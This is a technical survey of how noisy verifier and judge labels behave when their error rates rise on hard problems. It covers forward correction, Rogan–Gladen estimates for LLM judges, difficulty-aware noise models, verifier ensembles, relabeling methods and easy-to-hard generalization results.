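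Some measured rates fall on the wrong side of these thresholds. Zhou and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.51 on their hardest problems, which would make s 0.48 for a correct solution. They also measured a TNR of 0.17 on a strong model's wrong solutions, and with that rate the student would give those solutions an 86% chance of being correct. Fiedler reports 16 pairs of rates, from two judges marking two models' answers in four subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The TNRs range from 0.28 to 0.92, with five below 0.475, and two of the TPRs are below 0.525. The exact thresholds depend on each judge's rates on easy examples, but failures of this size are clearly not rare.

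Training can fail even when the average rate is above the threshold. Suppose the verifier has an overall TPR of 0.65 because it accepts nearly all hard algebra solutions but rejects nearly all hard geometry solutions. If the student can recognise geometry, it learns that geometry solutions are wrong. The thresholds apply separately to each kind of solution the student can distinguish, so systematic errors do more harm than scattered errors at the same average rate.

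Forward correction changes few yes-or-no decisions when the two easy error rates are similar. An uncorrected student switches its answer at q = 0.5, and a corrected one at 0.525. The correction matters more when the error rates differ widely, and it can then cause mistakes. If a verifier accepts 95% of correct easy solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, the correction moves the switching point to 0.675, because acceptance by such a lenient verifier is weak evidence. If the verifier's TPR drops to 0.65 on hard problems, the corrected student labels correct hard solutions as incorrect, while an uncorrected student would label them correctly.

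### Tests on image labels

Noise matrices that depend only on the class have had some success on data where the noise also depends on the example. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a weak image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and drew labels at random from its predicted probabilities. Although 60% of these labels were wrong, a network trained on them without correction had an error rate of only 28.3%, because the mistakes were scattered enough that the right category was often still the most likely label. Gold Loss Correction reduced the error rate to 26.9% when 1% of the images had gold labels. With gold labels for 10% of the images, the error rate was 19.2%, compared with 25.9% for uncorrected training on the same data.

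Clothing1M is a more natural test. It contains a million photos from online shops with unreliable labels, plus a smaller set with labels checked by people. Patrini and colleagues estimated a noise matrix from 50,000 checked images, and forward correction with this matrix raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the checked images alone gave 75.2%. Training the corrected network further on the checked images gave 80.4%, but they didn't do the same with the uncorrected network, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed.

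Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, had more success by re-estimating the matrix at each training step. Their method uses a small batch of gold images, with equal numbers from each category, and replaces weak labels when the network is confident that they are wrong. It achieved the best accuracy reported on Clothing1M at the time, even though it uses one matrix for all images and the noise in Clothing1M depends on the image. Kye and colleagues take this as evidence that an accurate class-only matrix helps even when the noise varies by image.

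These results are good evidence that a correction can be useful even when its assumption is false. They are weaker evidence about easy gold subsets, because none of these studies used gold images selected for being easy. A matrix estimated from a representative sample averages over easy and hard images, so it is roughly right for the dataset as a whole, whereas one estimated from easy images can be wrong for nearly all the others.

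### Correcting an automated judge's score

The same formula is common in evaluation, where a language model judges another model's answers and the question is what share of them are correct. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges:

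estimated accuracy = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The two cases above also apply to an audit, with the share of answers the judge accepts in place of q. If a model gets 30% of hard questions right, the corrected estimate would be 19% in Case A and 44% in Case B. In Case A, the judge's raw acceptance rate of 26.5% is closer to the truth than the corrected estimate.

Studies often have to use a single pair of rates for all their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments made the same criticism. The study corrected all the percentages with a sensitivity (TPR) of 87.1% and a specificity (TNR) of 96.8%. Pairs that included a human reviewer had low raw rates, around 5% to 8%, and at low rates a small change in specificity can greatly change the corrected figure.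 A raw rate of 6% becomes 3.3% after correction, but the right figure would be 1.8% if the judge's specificity on the real pairs were 95.5%. The study's main conclusions were the same with raw and corrected figures.

When Lee and colleagues describe the estimator as robust to differences between the gold set and the test set, they mean differences in the share of correct answers. In their simulation, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the gold set varied from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates compared, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but the simulated judge had the same TPR and TNR in both sets. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states more precisely that the gold set must be representative within each correctness class. Correct gold answers must resemble correct test answers, and incorrect gold answers must resemble incorrect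 test answers, but an easy gold subset meets neither condition.

Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem. In Case B, with 10,000 hard answers and the 2,000 gold labels above, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.46, but the true value is 0.30. The formula accounts for the limited number of examples, but not for the error from applying noise rates estimated on easy examples to hard ones. More easy gold labels would therefore only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

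Another popular correction, prediction-powered inference, has a similar weakness. In its basic form, it takes the judge's raw acceptance rate on the test set and adds the difference between true and judged accuracy in the gold set. In the example, 60% of the gold solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 61%, so the method subtracts one point. This gives 25.5% in Case A, which is better than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and 46.5% in Case B, which is worse.

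### Reusing rates on real data

The most direct test of reusing noise rates varies which model wrote the answers, not how hard the questions are. Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer MMLU-Pro questions, then had two stronger models judge their reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the gold set, measured each judge's noise rates on Qwen's answers, and applied those rates to both models.

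In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points behind, mainly because the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. When two models share the same rates, the correction divides the raw gap between them by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.38, which enlarges the gap but cannot reverse its sign. Using separate rates for each model removed the bias towards Qwen, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A version of prediction-powered inference with gold labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

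The published figures also allow a rough check across difficulty, which Fiedler did not make. Law was much harder than math for both models. Gemma got 33% of the law questions right and 74% of the math questions. Mistral Large, the judge, accepted 72% of Gemma's law answers. If a team had measured the judge's rates on Gemma's math answers (TPR 0.887, TNR 0.509) and used them for law, it would have estimated Gemma's law accuracy at 59%, which is better than the raw 72% but still far from 33%. As in Case B, the estimate is wrong because the judge's TNR was much lower on the harder questions, at 0.28. Law differs from math in more than difficulty, so this one case is only suggestive.

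Even rates measured on the right subject, Gemma's own law answers, were of little use, giving a corrected estimate of 2% with an interval from 0% to 38%. The judge accepted correct law answers only 14 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and the correction divides by that difference, which multiplies any sampling error by about seven. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions detects only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem. In one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true problem rate from a count of zero, so the only option was for people to check some of the cases.

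Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the data into groups, such as short and long answers, and correcting each group with its own rates. Groups based on difficulty would remove the mismatch, but this takes many gold labels for hard answers. Suppose a team in Case B obtains 100 such labels, half for correct answers and half for incorrect ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected accuracy would have a margin of error of about 41 percentage points. If the team instead labeled 100 randomly chosen hard answers and counted the correct ones, the margin would be about 9 points.

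Real judges often have the same disadvantage. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. None of the seven produced a corrected estimate more precise than a direct count using the same human labels. On AlpacaEval, which they use as an example of an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini's corrected estimate was more precise than the direct count. A direct count only gives an overall score, so a team that wants to train a student on the rest of the hard examples still needs to know how far to trust each weak label.

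## Noise models that let error rates vary with difficulty

If a verifier errs more on hard problems, a natural fix is to model its error rates as functions of the example rather than as constants. Forward correction still works with TPR(x) and TNR(x) in place of TPR and TNR, provided the functions are right. But a team with gold labels only for easy examples can measure these functions only on those examples. To estimate the rates on hard examples, the team must assume how the rates change with difficulty or use some other evidence about the hard examples.

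### Models with a difficulty for each item

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed an early model of this kind, called GLAD, for photos that several people have labeled. It gives each labeler an ability α and each photo a positive number β, which is high for easy photos and close to zero for hard ones. The chance that a yes-or-no label is right is

P(label correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

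A labeler with α = 1 is right 95% of the time on an easy photo (β = 3) and 55% of the time on a hard one (β = 0.2).

GLAD estimates labelers' abilities, photos' difficulties and the true labels together. It starts with guesses for the abilities and difficulties and uses them to calculate how likely each possible label is to be the true one, giving more weight to abler labelers. It then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing much. If a team has gold labels for some photos, it can hold those labels constant, which helps the model estimate everything else.

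Modeling difficulty can make inferred labels much more accurate. In one simulation, all 50 labelers were always right on 500 easy images, but on 500 hard ones the good labelers were right 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for an older model that ignores difficulty and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives a ratio of 25 good labelers to one bad, but majority voting would then hardly ever fail, so the ratio was presumably the reverse. In a test where real labelers distinguished genuine smiles from polite ones in 160 photos, GLAD's labels matched those of experts on 78% of the photos, compared with 72% for majority voting.

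However, GLAD infers a photo's difficulty from the labels on that photo, so it needs several labels per photo, as *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining language-model judges, points out. If each pool example has only one weak label, a team would have to predict β from the example's content, using a predictor trained on other examples.

Under this formula, the accuracy of any labeler with positive ability falls towards 50% as items get harder, but never below it. In the Rasch model, accuracy depends on ability minus difficulty and can fall towards zero. The two formulas can fit easy items about equally well but predict different accuracies on hard ones. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the Rasch model to language models that grade short answers. It also describes a more flexible version with a discrimination parameter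 for each item, which controls how sharply accuracy changes with ability.

Real verifiers do fall below chance. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge answers to reasoning questions, in some conditions without a reference answer. Even without a reference, all seven accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones on the easier part of the benchmark, but none did on the harder part, where the sample had only 100 answers. GLAD could not represent this reversal because it gives a labeler's ability the same sign for every item.

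### A transition matrix for each example

Researchers working on image labels have developed several ways to estimate T(x), the separate transition matrix for each example. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that weak labels alone cannot determine T(x) without further assumptions.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, train a neural network to output the matrix. They have no gold labels, so they pick out examples whose true label they can infer confidently and use those instead. (Strictly, they infer the most probable true label, which is the same thing when every example has one definite label.)

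One method assumes that an example's chance of getting any particular wrong weak label is at most ρmax, where ρmax is below 1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the weak labels to estimate the probability of each weak label for each example. If the estimated probability of some label y is above (1 + ρmax)/2, the method keeps the example and treats y as its true label.

The threshold follows from the bound. Let η be the probability that y is the true label. The weak label is then y with a probability of at most

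η + (1 − η)ρmax

If η is one half or less, this is at most (1 + ρmax)/2. A probability above the threshold therefore means y is more likely than not to be the true label.

Yang and colleagues then train a second network, the transition network, on the kept examples. For each example, it learns to output a matrix whose row for the inferred label gives a high probability to the actual weak label. Finally, they apply the transition network to every example and use its matrices in forward correction. This step transfers noise estimates from clear cases to unclear ones, which Yang and colleagues say will work if the remaining examples share the same pattern of noise.

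The selection rule makes it hard for the network to learn about severe noise. When an example has a definite true label, the probability that its weak label is right is 1 minus its error rate. If the first classifier is accurate, the example therefore passes the threshold only if its error rate is below (1 − ρmax)/2. Yang and colleagues set ρmax to 0.3 in all their experiments, which limits the error rate of kept examples to 35%. A team that expected error rates of up to 80% on hard problems would have to set ρmax to 0.8 and could then train only on examples with error rates below 10%.

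If ρmax is too low, wrong labels pass the threshold. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of a strong model's wrong math solutions. With a threshold of 0.65, those solutions would enter the training set as correct, and the transition network would learn that the verifier is reliable on them.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels wrong, Yang and colleagues kept 27,983 of 50,000 images, and 98% of the inferred labels were right. With half the labels wrong, they kept only 8,029 images, and 94% of those had the right label.

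| Training method | CIFAR-10, 10% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.5% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 72.4% | 52.3% | 69.9% |
| Transition network | 82.2% | 60.3% | 73.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about hard examples, though, because error rates in the generated noise did not rise with difficulty. Yang and colleagues drew each image's chance of a wrong label at random around a common average, and the image's content influenced only which wrong label it got. The results therefore can't show whether a transition network trained on clear images would predict higher error rates for hard ones. The 3.5-point gain on Clothing1M is more persuasive because the noise there is real, but Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for easy and hard photos.

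Cheng and colleagues also begin with confidently labeled examples, but they add a penalty when similar examples get different matrices. This is a reasonable way to estimate matrices for examples close to the confidently labeled ones. But an olympiad proof may not resemble any of those examples, and then the penalty does little to determine its matrix.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Another approach is to measure the noise on the hard examples themselves, using only their weak labels. Zhu and colleagues compare the weak labels of an example and its two nearest neighbors, on the assumption that all three have the same true label. Suppose there are two classes, a share p of examples belongs to the first, and the error rates are e₁ and e₂. The chance that all three weak labels name the first class is

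p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

Similar equations hold for the other combinations of labels, and together they determine p, e₁ and e₂. Solving them separately for small groups of similar images gives each group its own matrix of error rates. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, accuracy was 77.4% with 300 local matrices and 70.7% with a single matrix. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and therefore far more error rates to estimate, the local matrices did slightly worse (49.8% against 53.0%).

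This method's assumptions are doubtful for hard proofs. A correct proof and one with a subtle gap may be nearest neighbors with different true labels. Also, if a verifier rejects every proof of a certain kind, the neighbors' labels always agree, and the equations give an error rate of zero.

Several verifiers can take the place of several neighbors. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, which combines up to 33 verifiers to choose the best of 100 answers that a model has generated. If π is the share of correct answers and two verifiers err independently, then

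P(both accept) = π × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − π)(1 − TNR₁)(1 − TNR₂)

Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate π from labels on about 1% of the questions. They count how often each pair of verifiers gives each combination of verdicts, and fit the TPRs and TNRs to these counts. They then use Bayes' rule to turn the verdicts on an answer into a probability that it is correct. Given 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter model, Weaver chose a correct one for 87.7% of questions on average over four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions.

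This needs far fewer gold labels than counting each verifier's errors directly, but if those labels cover only easy questions, π will be too high for the hard ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that Weaver has trouble with very hard sets such as AIMO, a collection of competition problems, because few of the generated answers are correct.

In an appendix to the Weaver paper, the researchers test whether Weaver improves when its error rates can vary with difficulty. They sorted questions by the share of generated answers that were correct, divided them into up to five equal clusters, and fitted a separate model to each. They also searched for the best threshold for turning a verifier's score into a verdict. The best combination raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 74.8% for answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.7% to 88.7% for answers from a 70-billion-parameter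 model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the true correctness of every answer to form the clusters, and a team with a weakly labeled pool doesn't have that information. These gains therefore don't show that a team could do the same without hard gold labels. They suggest estimating difficulty from a labeled subset in future work. Some of the gain comes from the thresholds. When they optimized the thresholds first and then added clusters, accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 85.8% with one cluster to 79.3% with five.

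One likely reason is that sorting by difficulty leaves some clusters with almost no correct answers and others with almost no incorrect ones. With independent errors, the rate at which two verifiers both accept exceeds the rate expected by chance by

π(1 − π)(TPR₁ + TNR₁ − 1)(TPR₂ + TNR₂ − 1)

If TPR + TNR is 1.5 for each verifier, the excess is 0.06 when half the answers are correct but only 0.005 when 2% are. Estimating such a small excess accurately takes a lot of data, and each cluster has less data than the full set.

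Weaver also assumes that verifiers err independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 30% of answers are correct and that three verifiers each have a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.80. If the verifiers err independently, the equations recover the right rates. If their verdicts instead have a correlation of 0.25 among correct answers and also among incorrect ones, the equations attribute the extra agreement to accuracy and give a TPR of 0.82 and a TNR of 0.85. A correlation of 0.25 is close to what researchers have measured between different models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.03 between their verifiers' scores, but they attribute the diminishing returns from adding verifiers to shared biases on hard examples.

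*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with terms for how strongly each pair of judges' verdicts depend on each other, which can differ between correct and incorrect answers. Verdicts are even more dependent when they come from asking one model repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per answer, and on the easier part of the benchmark these carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A statistical model that treated all ten as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

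### Extrapolating from easy levels to hard ones

Suppose a team groups its problems into five difficulty levels and has gold labels for levels 1 to 3. The verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct solutions at level 1, 6% at level 2 and 12% at level 3, an average of 7% if the levels are the same size. The rate rises with difficulty, so the team fits a logistic curve, in which each level multiplies the odds of a false rejection by the same factor, here about 2.1. The curve predicts 22% at level 4 and 38% at level 5.

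If errors keep rising smoothly with difficulty, 38% may be about right. But verifiers often judge a solution by solving the problem themselves, and the false rejection rate can jump once the problems are too hard for them. A verifier that solves only a fifth of level-5 problems, and rejects any answer that differs from its own, would wrongly reject 80% of correct solutions.

The table gives a student's estimate of the share of correct level-5 solutions after forward correction. The true share is 30%, the TNR is 0.90 at every level, and the student cannot tell the solutions apart.

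| False rejection rate used in the correction | Actual rate is 38% | Actual rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (average of levels 1 to 3) | 19% | 4% |
| 38% (logistic curve) | 30% | 6% |

A correction based on a curve of error rate against difficulty removes the bias completely if the curve is right. But if the error rate jumps on hard examples, the correction is hardly better than one based on the average error rate, even though its predicted error rate is much closer to the actual one.

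The gold labels can't show which curve is right, because with 500 correct solutions per level, several curves fit levels 1 to 3 within sampling error. A straight line through the same three points predicts about 20% at level 5, a logistic curve that levels off at 50% predicts 31%, and a rate that doubles at every level reaches 48%. The 95% interval for the ordinary logistic prediction is about 22% to 56%, but it allows only for sampling error and assumes the logistic shape is right.

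Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges that marked AI agents' attempts at web tasks. The judges' TPRs fell from between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of attempts to between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Length isn't the same as difficulty, and Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not have caused the drop. Still, TPRs measured on short attempts would have been far too high for long ones.

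Ameur and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, gold labels determine a judge's error rates only for the kinds of attempt that the labels cover. When other kinds are present, they recommend reporting the lowest and highest possible values of the true success rate. In a simulated example, successes in the covered groups made up 44.5% of all attempts, and 20% of attempts were in groups without usable gold labels. Anywhere from none to all of that 20% could have succeeded, so the overall success rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from short attempts gave 43.1%, which is below the lowest possible value. For a team whose gold labels cover no hard problems, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 100% for the share of hard solutions that are correct.

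Any such curve also requires a difficulty level for every example in the pool. Zhang and Martinez asked the judges to rate difficulty from 1 to 5, but the ratings correlated only weakly with actual errors, from 0.18 to 0.31. Accounting for them removed at most 35% of the unexplained variation in error rates between answers, and less than 15% for four of the six judges for which they could make the comparison.

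### Testing the curve on the hardest gold level

A team can test its curve before relying on it by fitting it without the hardest level that has gold labels, then comparing the predicted error rate at that level with the rate measured from those labels. In the example, a logistic curve through 3% and 6% predicts about 12% at level 3, which matches the observed rate. If the observed rate had been 40%, the curve would have failed one level beyond its data, and the team would have no reason to trust it two levels beyond.

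Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The curve passes here whether the rate at level 5 is 38% or 80%, because data from levels 1 to 3 can't reveal a jump at higher levels. The test would also detect only a large discrepancy, since with 500 correct solutions at each of levels 1 and 2, the 95% interval for the level-3 prediction runs from about 5% to 24%. It also helps to have the verifier solve some level-4 and level-5 problems with whole-number answers. If its success rate collapses, a jump in false rejections is likely.

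Gold labels from the pool itself are more reliable than any of these tests. Ameur and colleagues simulated judges whose error rates varied across 48 kinds of attempt. With 600 gold labels, only 21% of the attempts under evaluation belonged to kinds with enough labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and the estimated success rate was off by 19 percentage points on average. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by 8 points. The researchers also tried having people check a random 12% of the attempts under evaluation, then using those checks to correct a model's predictions for the rest. The average error was then about 2 points.

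Random checks are feasible only if experts can label the hard cases, but a rough estimate of the false rejection rate may not require many labels. With gold labels for 50 correct level-5 solutions, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 38% from one of 80%. If 30% of level-5 solutions are correct, experts would have to check about 170 to find those 50.

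## Relabeling models trained on easy gold labels

A noise rate measures how often a labeler errs, while a relabeling model, or relabeler, replaces individual labels. A relabeler could correct a specific mistake that a noise rate can't identify, such as a verifier's rejection of a valid olympiad proof. But it would have to judge hard examples correctly after learning only from easy ones. Several groups have tested whether language models can learn to handle hard questions from easy training data, and their results conflict.

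### How a relabeler replaces labels

The team whose verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 on 2,000 gold solutions, 1,200 of them correct, can train a relabeler on those solutions. For each one, the relabeler receives the problem, the solution and the verifier's label, and outputs h, the probability that the solution is correct. The training loss is −ln h if the gold label is "correct" and −ln(1 − h) if it is "incorrect", averaged over the 2,000 solutions. The team then runs the trained relabeler on the other 98,000 solutions. It can replace the verifier's label with "correct" if h is above 0.5 and "incorrect" otherwise, or use h itself as a soft label, so that the student learns to predict a probability.

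The verifier is wrong on only 140 of the 2,000 solutions in the gold subset (60 false rejections and 80 false acceptances), so a relabeler that copied the verifier would be right 93% of the time. The relabeler can learn when to change the weak label only from those 140 errors, all of which are on easy problems.

CANOLA, a 2026 framework by Nguyen and colleagues, needs no gold labels and builds its own trusted subset. It first trains two networks on the whole noisy dataset. One network then continues training on all the data, while the second trains only on the trusted subset. CANOLA adds an example to this subset whenever the first network's prediction matches the example's given label. Later, it adds an example only if both networks' predictions match the label. CANOLA then uses the second network's predictions to estimate a transition matrix for the dataset.

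In the next phase, the second network trains on all the data with forward correction, using this matrix. Once its loss has settled, CANOLA blends the network's predictions with the current labels:

new label = α × network's prediction + (1 − α) × current label

Here each label is a list of probabilities, one per category, and α is between 0 and 1. CANOLA repeats both phases about ten times, then assigns each example its most probable category.

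Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA on 18 combinations of dataset and labeler, including the shop photos of Clothing1M. It reduced the share of wrong labels in all 18, by about a quarter on average. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels in four cases, along with results for two rival methods that rely on the labels of similar examples. DOCTA takes a vote among those labels, and SiDyP uses them as candidates that a diffusion model refines.

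| Dataset and labeler | Before | DOCTA | SiDyP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics), language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics), language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| RESISC45 (aerial photos), language model | 35.9 | 33.7 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Clothing1M (shop photos), original labels | 38.3 | 35.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

CANOLA's trusted subset has much the same weakness as an easy gold subset. It includes an example only if a network's prediction matches its label, so examples that are hard for the network tend to be left out even when their labels are right. The subset can also include wrong labels if the labeler repeats a mistake often enough for both networks to learn it.

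### When correct labels get overwritten

Relabeling can also replace a right label with a wrong one. Kye and colleagues call this miscorrection, a term they also use for wrong labels left in place. For example, one of the aerial photos shows a meadow that looks a lot like a forest. A language model had correctly labeled it "meadow", but all the correction methods in the comparison flagged the label as suspicious. DOCTA and SiDyP changed it to "forest", while CANOLA ended with the right label.

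This kind of mistake is more likely on hard examples. Neural networks usually learn simple, common patterns before unusual cases, so a correct label on an unusual example looks much like an error because the network's prediction disagrees with both. Nguyen and colleagues call such examples "hard-but-clean" and warn that a network can train on its own wrong corrections and become more confident in them.

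Gradual updates make this less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose α is 0.5 and the network gives the meadow photo a 70% probability of being a forest. If that prediction doesn't change, the label is 65% meadow after one round and 47.5% after two, so "forest" becomes the more likely class. After ten rounds, the original label has a weight of only 0.1%. A correct label is kept only if the network's predictions improve in the meantime. This does seem to happen, since gradual updates left 21.2% of the aerial photos with wrong labels, while immediate replacement left 28.7%.

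Let e be the share of labels that are wrong before relabeling, r the share of these that the relabeler repairs, and m the share of right labels that it spoils. Then

error after relabeling = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)m

Suppose 80% of a pool is easy, with e = 0.10, r = 0.70 and m = 0.02, and 20% is hard, with e = 0.30, r = 0.30 and m = 0.20. Relabeling cuts the error rate on easy examples from 10% to 4.8% but raises it on hard ones from 30% to 35%. The error rate across the whole pool still falls from 14% to 10.8%, so a team that checked only the overall figure would miss the increase on hard examples.

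Nguyen and colleagues don't report error rates by difficulty, but one of their results shows that lowering the overall error rate doesn't always produce a better classifier. On OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images labeled by a small classifier, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels from 17.9% to 14.8%. A new classifier trained on the corrected labels had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 82.7, compared with 86.8 for one trained on the original labels. DOCTA left the same share of labels wrong as CANOLA, but a classifier trained on its labels scored 87.1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it matters which labels a method corrects, not only how many.

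Kye and colleagues relabel an image only when the network is confident, and they limit the damage from wrong corrections in two ways. They restore the image's original label if the network's confidence later drops below a threshold. They also keep re-estimating the transition matrix, which lets the training loss account for errors among the corrected labels. However, using a single matrix means treating all corrected labels as equally doubtful. If miscorrections are concentrated on hard images and the gold images are easy, the matrix will underestimate how common miscorrections are.

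### An error that more data doesn't remove

A strong model can also relabel examples without any training on gold labels. In label refinement, a researcher shows the strong model some examples with their weak labels and asks it for new labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, refined labels keep some error however much data is available. Training directly on the weak labels has the same limitation.

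Their model assumes that the strong model contains several "concepts", or ways of answering, and that the desired behavior uses the same concepts in different proportions. For instance, the strong model may mix two personas when researchers want only one. Weak labels help it to infer which concept to use, but the inference is imperfect. For a given question, the probability that a refined label comes from concept k is

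sum over all k′ of (desired share of k′) × P(strong model infers k, given weak labels produced under k′)

Suppose researchers want only persona A, which is right 95% of the time, and the weak labels lead the strong model to infer A with a probability of 85%. If persona B is right 40% of the time, the refined labels are right about 87% of the time (0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 40%). Refining the labels of more questions in the same way would not raise this figure.

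The size of the error depends on the strong model's assumptions about the weak labeler. If the weak labels are far from what those assumptions predict under every wrong concept, the strong model can rule those concepts out and the error is small. But if the labeler errs in a way the assumptions don't predict, even the right concept may seem to fit badly, and the error can be large. A relabeler trained on easy gold labels could fail in a similar way, because it learns how the verifier errs on easy problems, and the verifier may err differently on hard ones. The theorem doesn't directly cover that case, since it involves neither gold labels nor differences in difficulty.

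Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does reach the right answer in their model, using weak labels only to identify which of the strong model's own behaviors is wanted. In a small experiment, they grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and trained GPT-4o-mini on it. This taught it the desired persona without reducing its accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, and training on the weak labels made the model less accurate. They consider the procedure idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Still, imperfect or easy labels might be enough if they are only needed to bring out something the model can already do.

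### Experiments in which easy training data works

Hase and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of a language model on hard questions: one that had seen no examples, one that had learned from easy examples, and one that had learned from hard examples. All the training labels were correct. Their score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

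If the three accuracies are 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, SGR is 7/10, or 70%.

The questions came from four datasets: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and math (from MMLU), trivia that requires several facts (StrategyQA), and math word problems (GSM8K). For ARC, easy meant grades 3 to 5 and hard meant grade 8. For GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues put eight or ten examples in its prompt, or used 160 examples to train a simple classifier on its internal activations or to fine-tune it lightly.

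With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% for every human measure of difficulty tested. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Results were similar for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and for a measure of difficulty based on smaller models' errors. The clearest exception was GSM8K, where a model fine-tuned on easy problems did noticeably worse on hard problems than a model fine-tuned on hard problems.

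Wider gaps in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college-level questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones, so ten third-grade questions still provided more than half of the improvement that ten college questions did.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, and that this works about equally well at any difficulty. They don't think the examples merely show the model what format to use. When they tried trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. They couldn't check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, so some of the knowledge drawn out may have been memorized answers.

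SGR only compares training on easy data with training on hard data, so a model with a high SGR can still be inaccurate on hard questions. All the models did worse on harder questions. A relabeler with an SGR of 100% could be right on only 65% of olympiad solutions. If the verifier is right on 70%, replacing its labels with the relabeler's would make them less accurate.

A relabeler in the math example only has to judge solutions, which may transfer better to hard problems than writing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score solutions or individual steps. They trained both on the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a competition dataset, and tested them on all five. The generators were versions of Llemma, a math model, and the evaluators were reward models.

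The generators transferred fairly well when trained on worked solutions. The 34-billion-parameter generator, trained on the better of two training sets, solved 32.2% of test problems after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels. On the hard problems alone, 7-billion-parameter generators trained on easy problems did slightly better than those trained on all levels (14.9% against 13.7% with the better training set), but the test had only about 260 hard problems, so the difference is three problems.

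Sun and colleagues used the evaluators to choose among many solutions to the same problem by weighted voting, which adds up the evaluator's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Even with an evaluator trained only on easy problems, weighted voting beat a majority vote, and by a wider margin on hard problems. They conclude that evaluators transfer to hard problems better than generators do.

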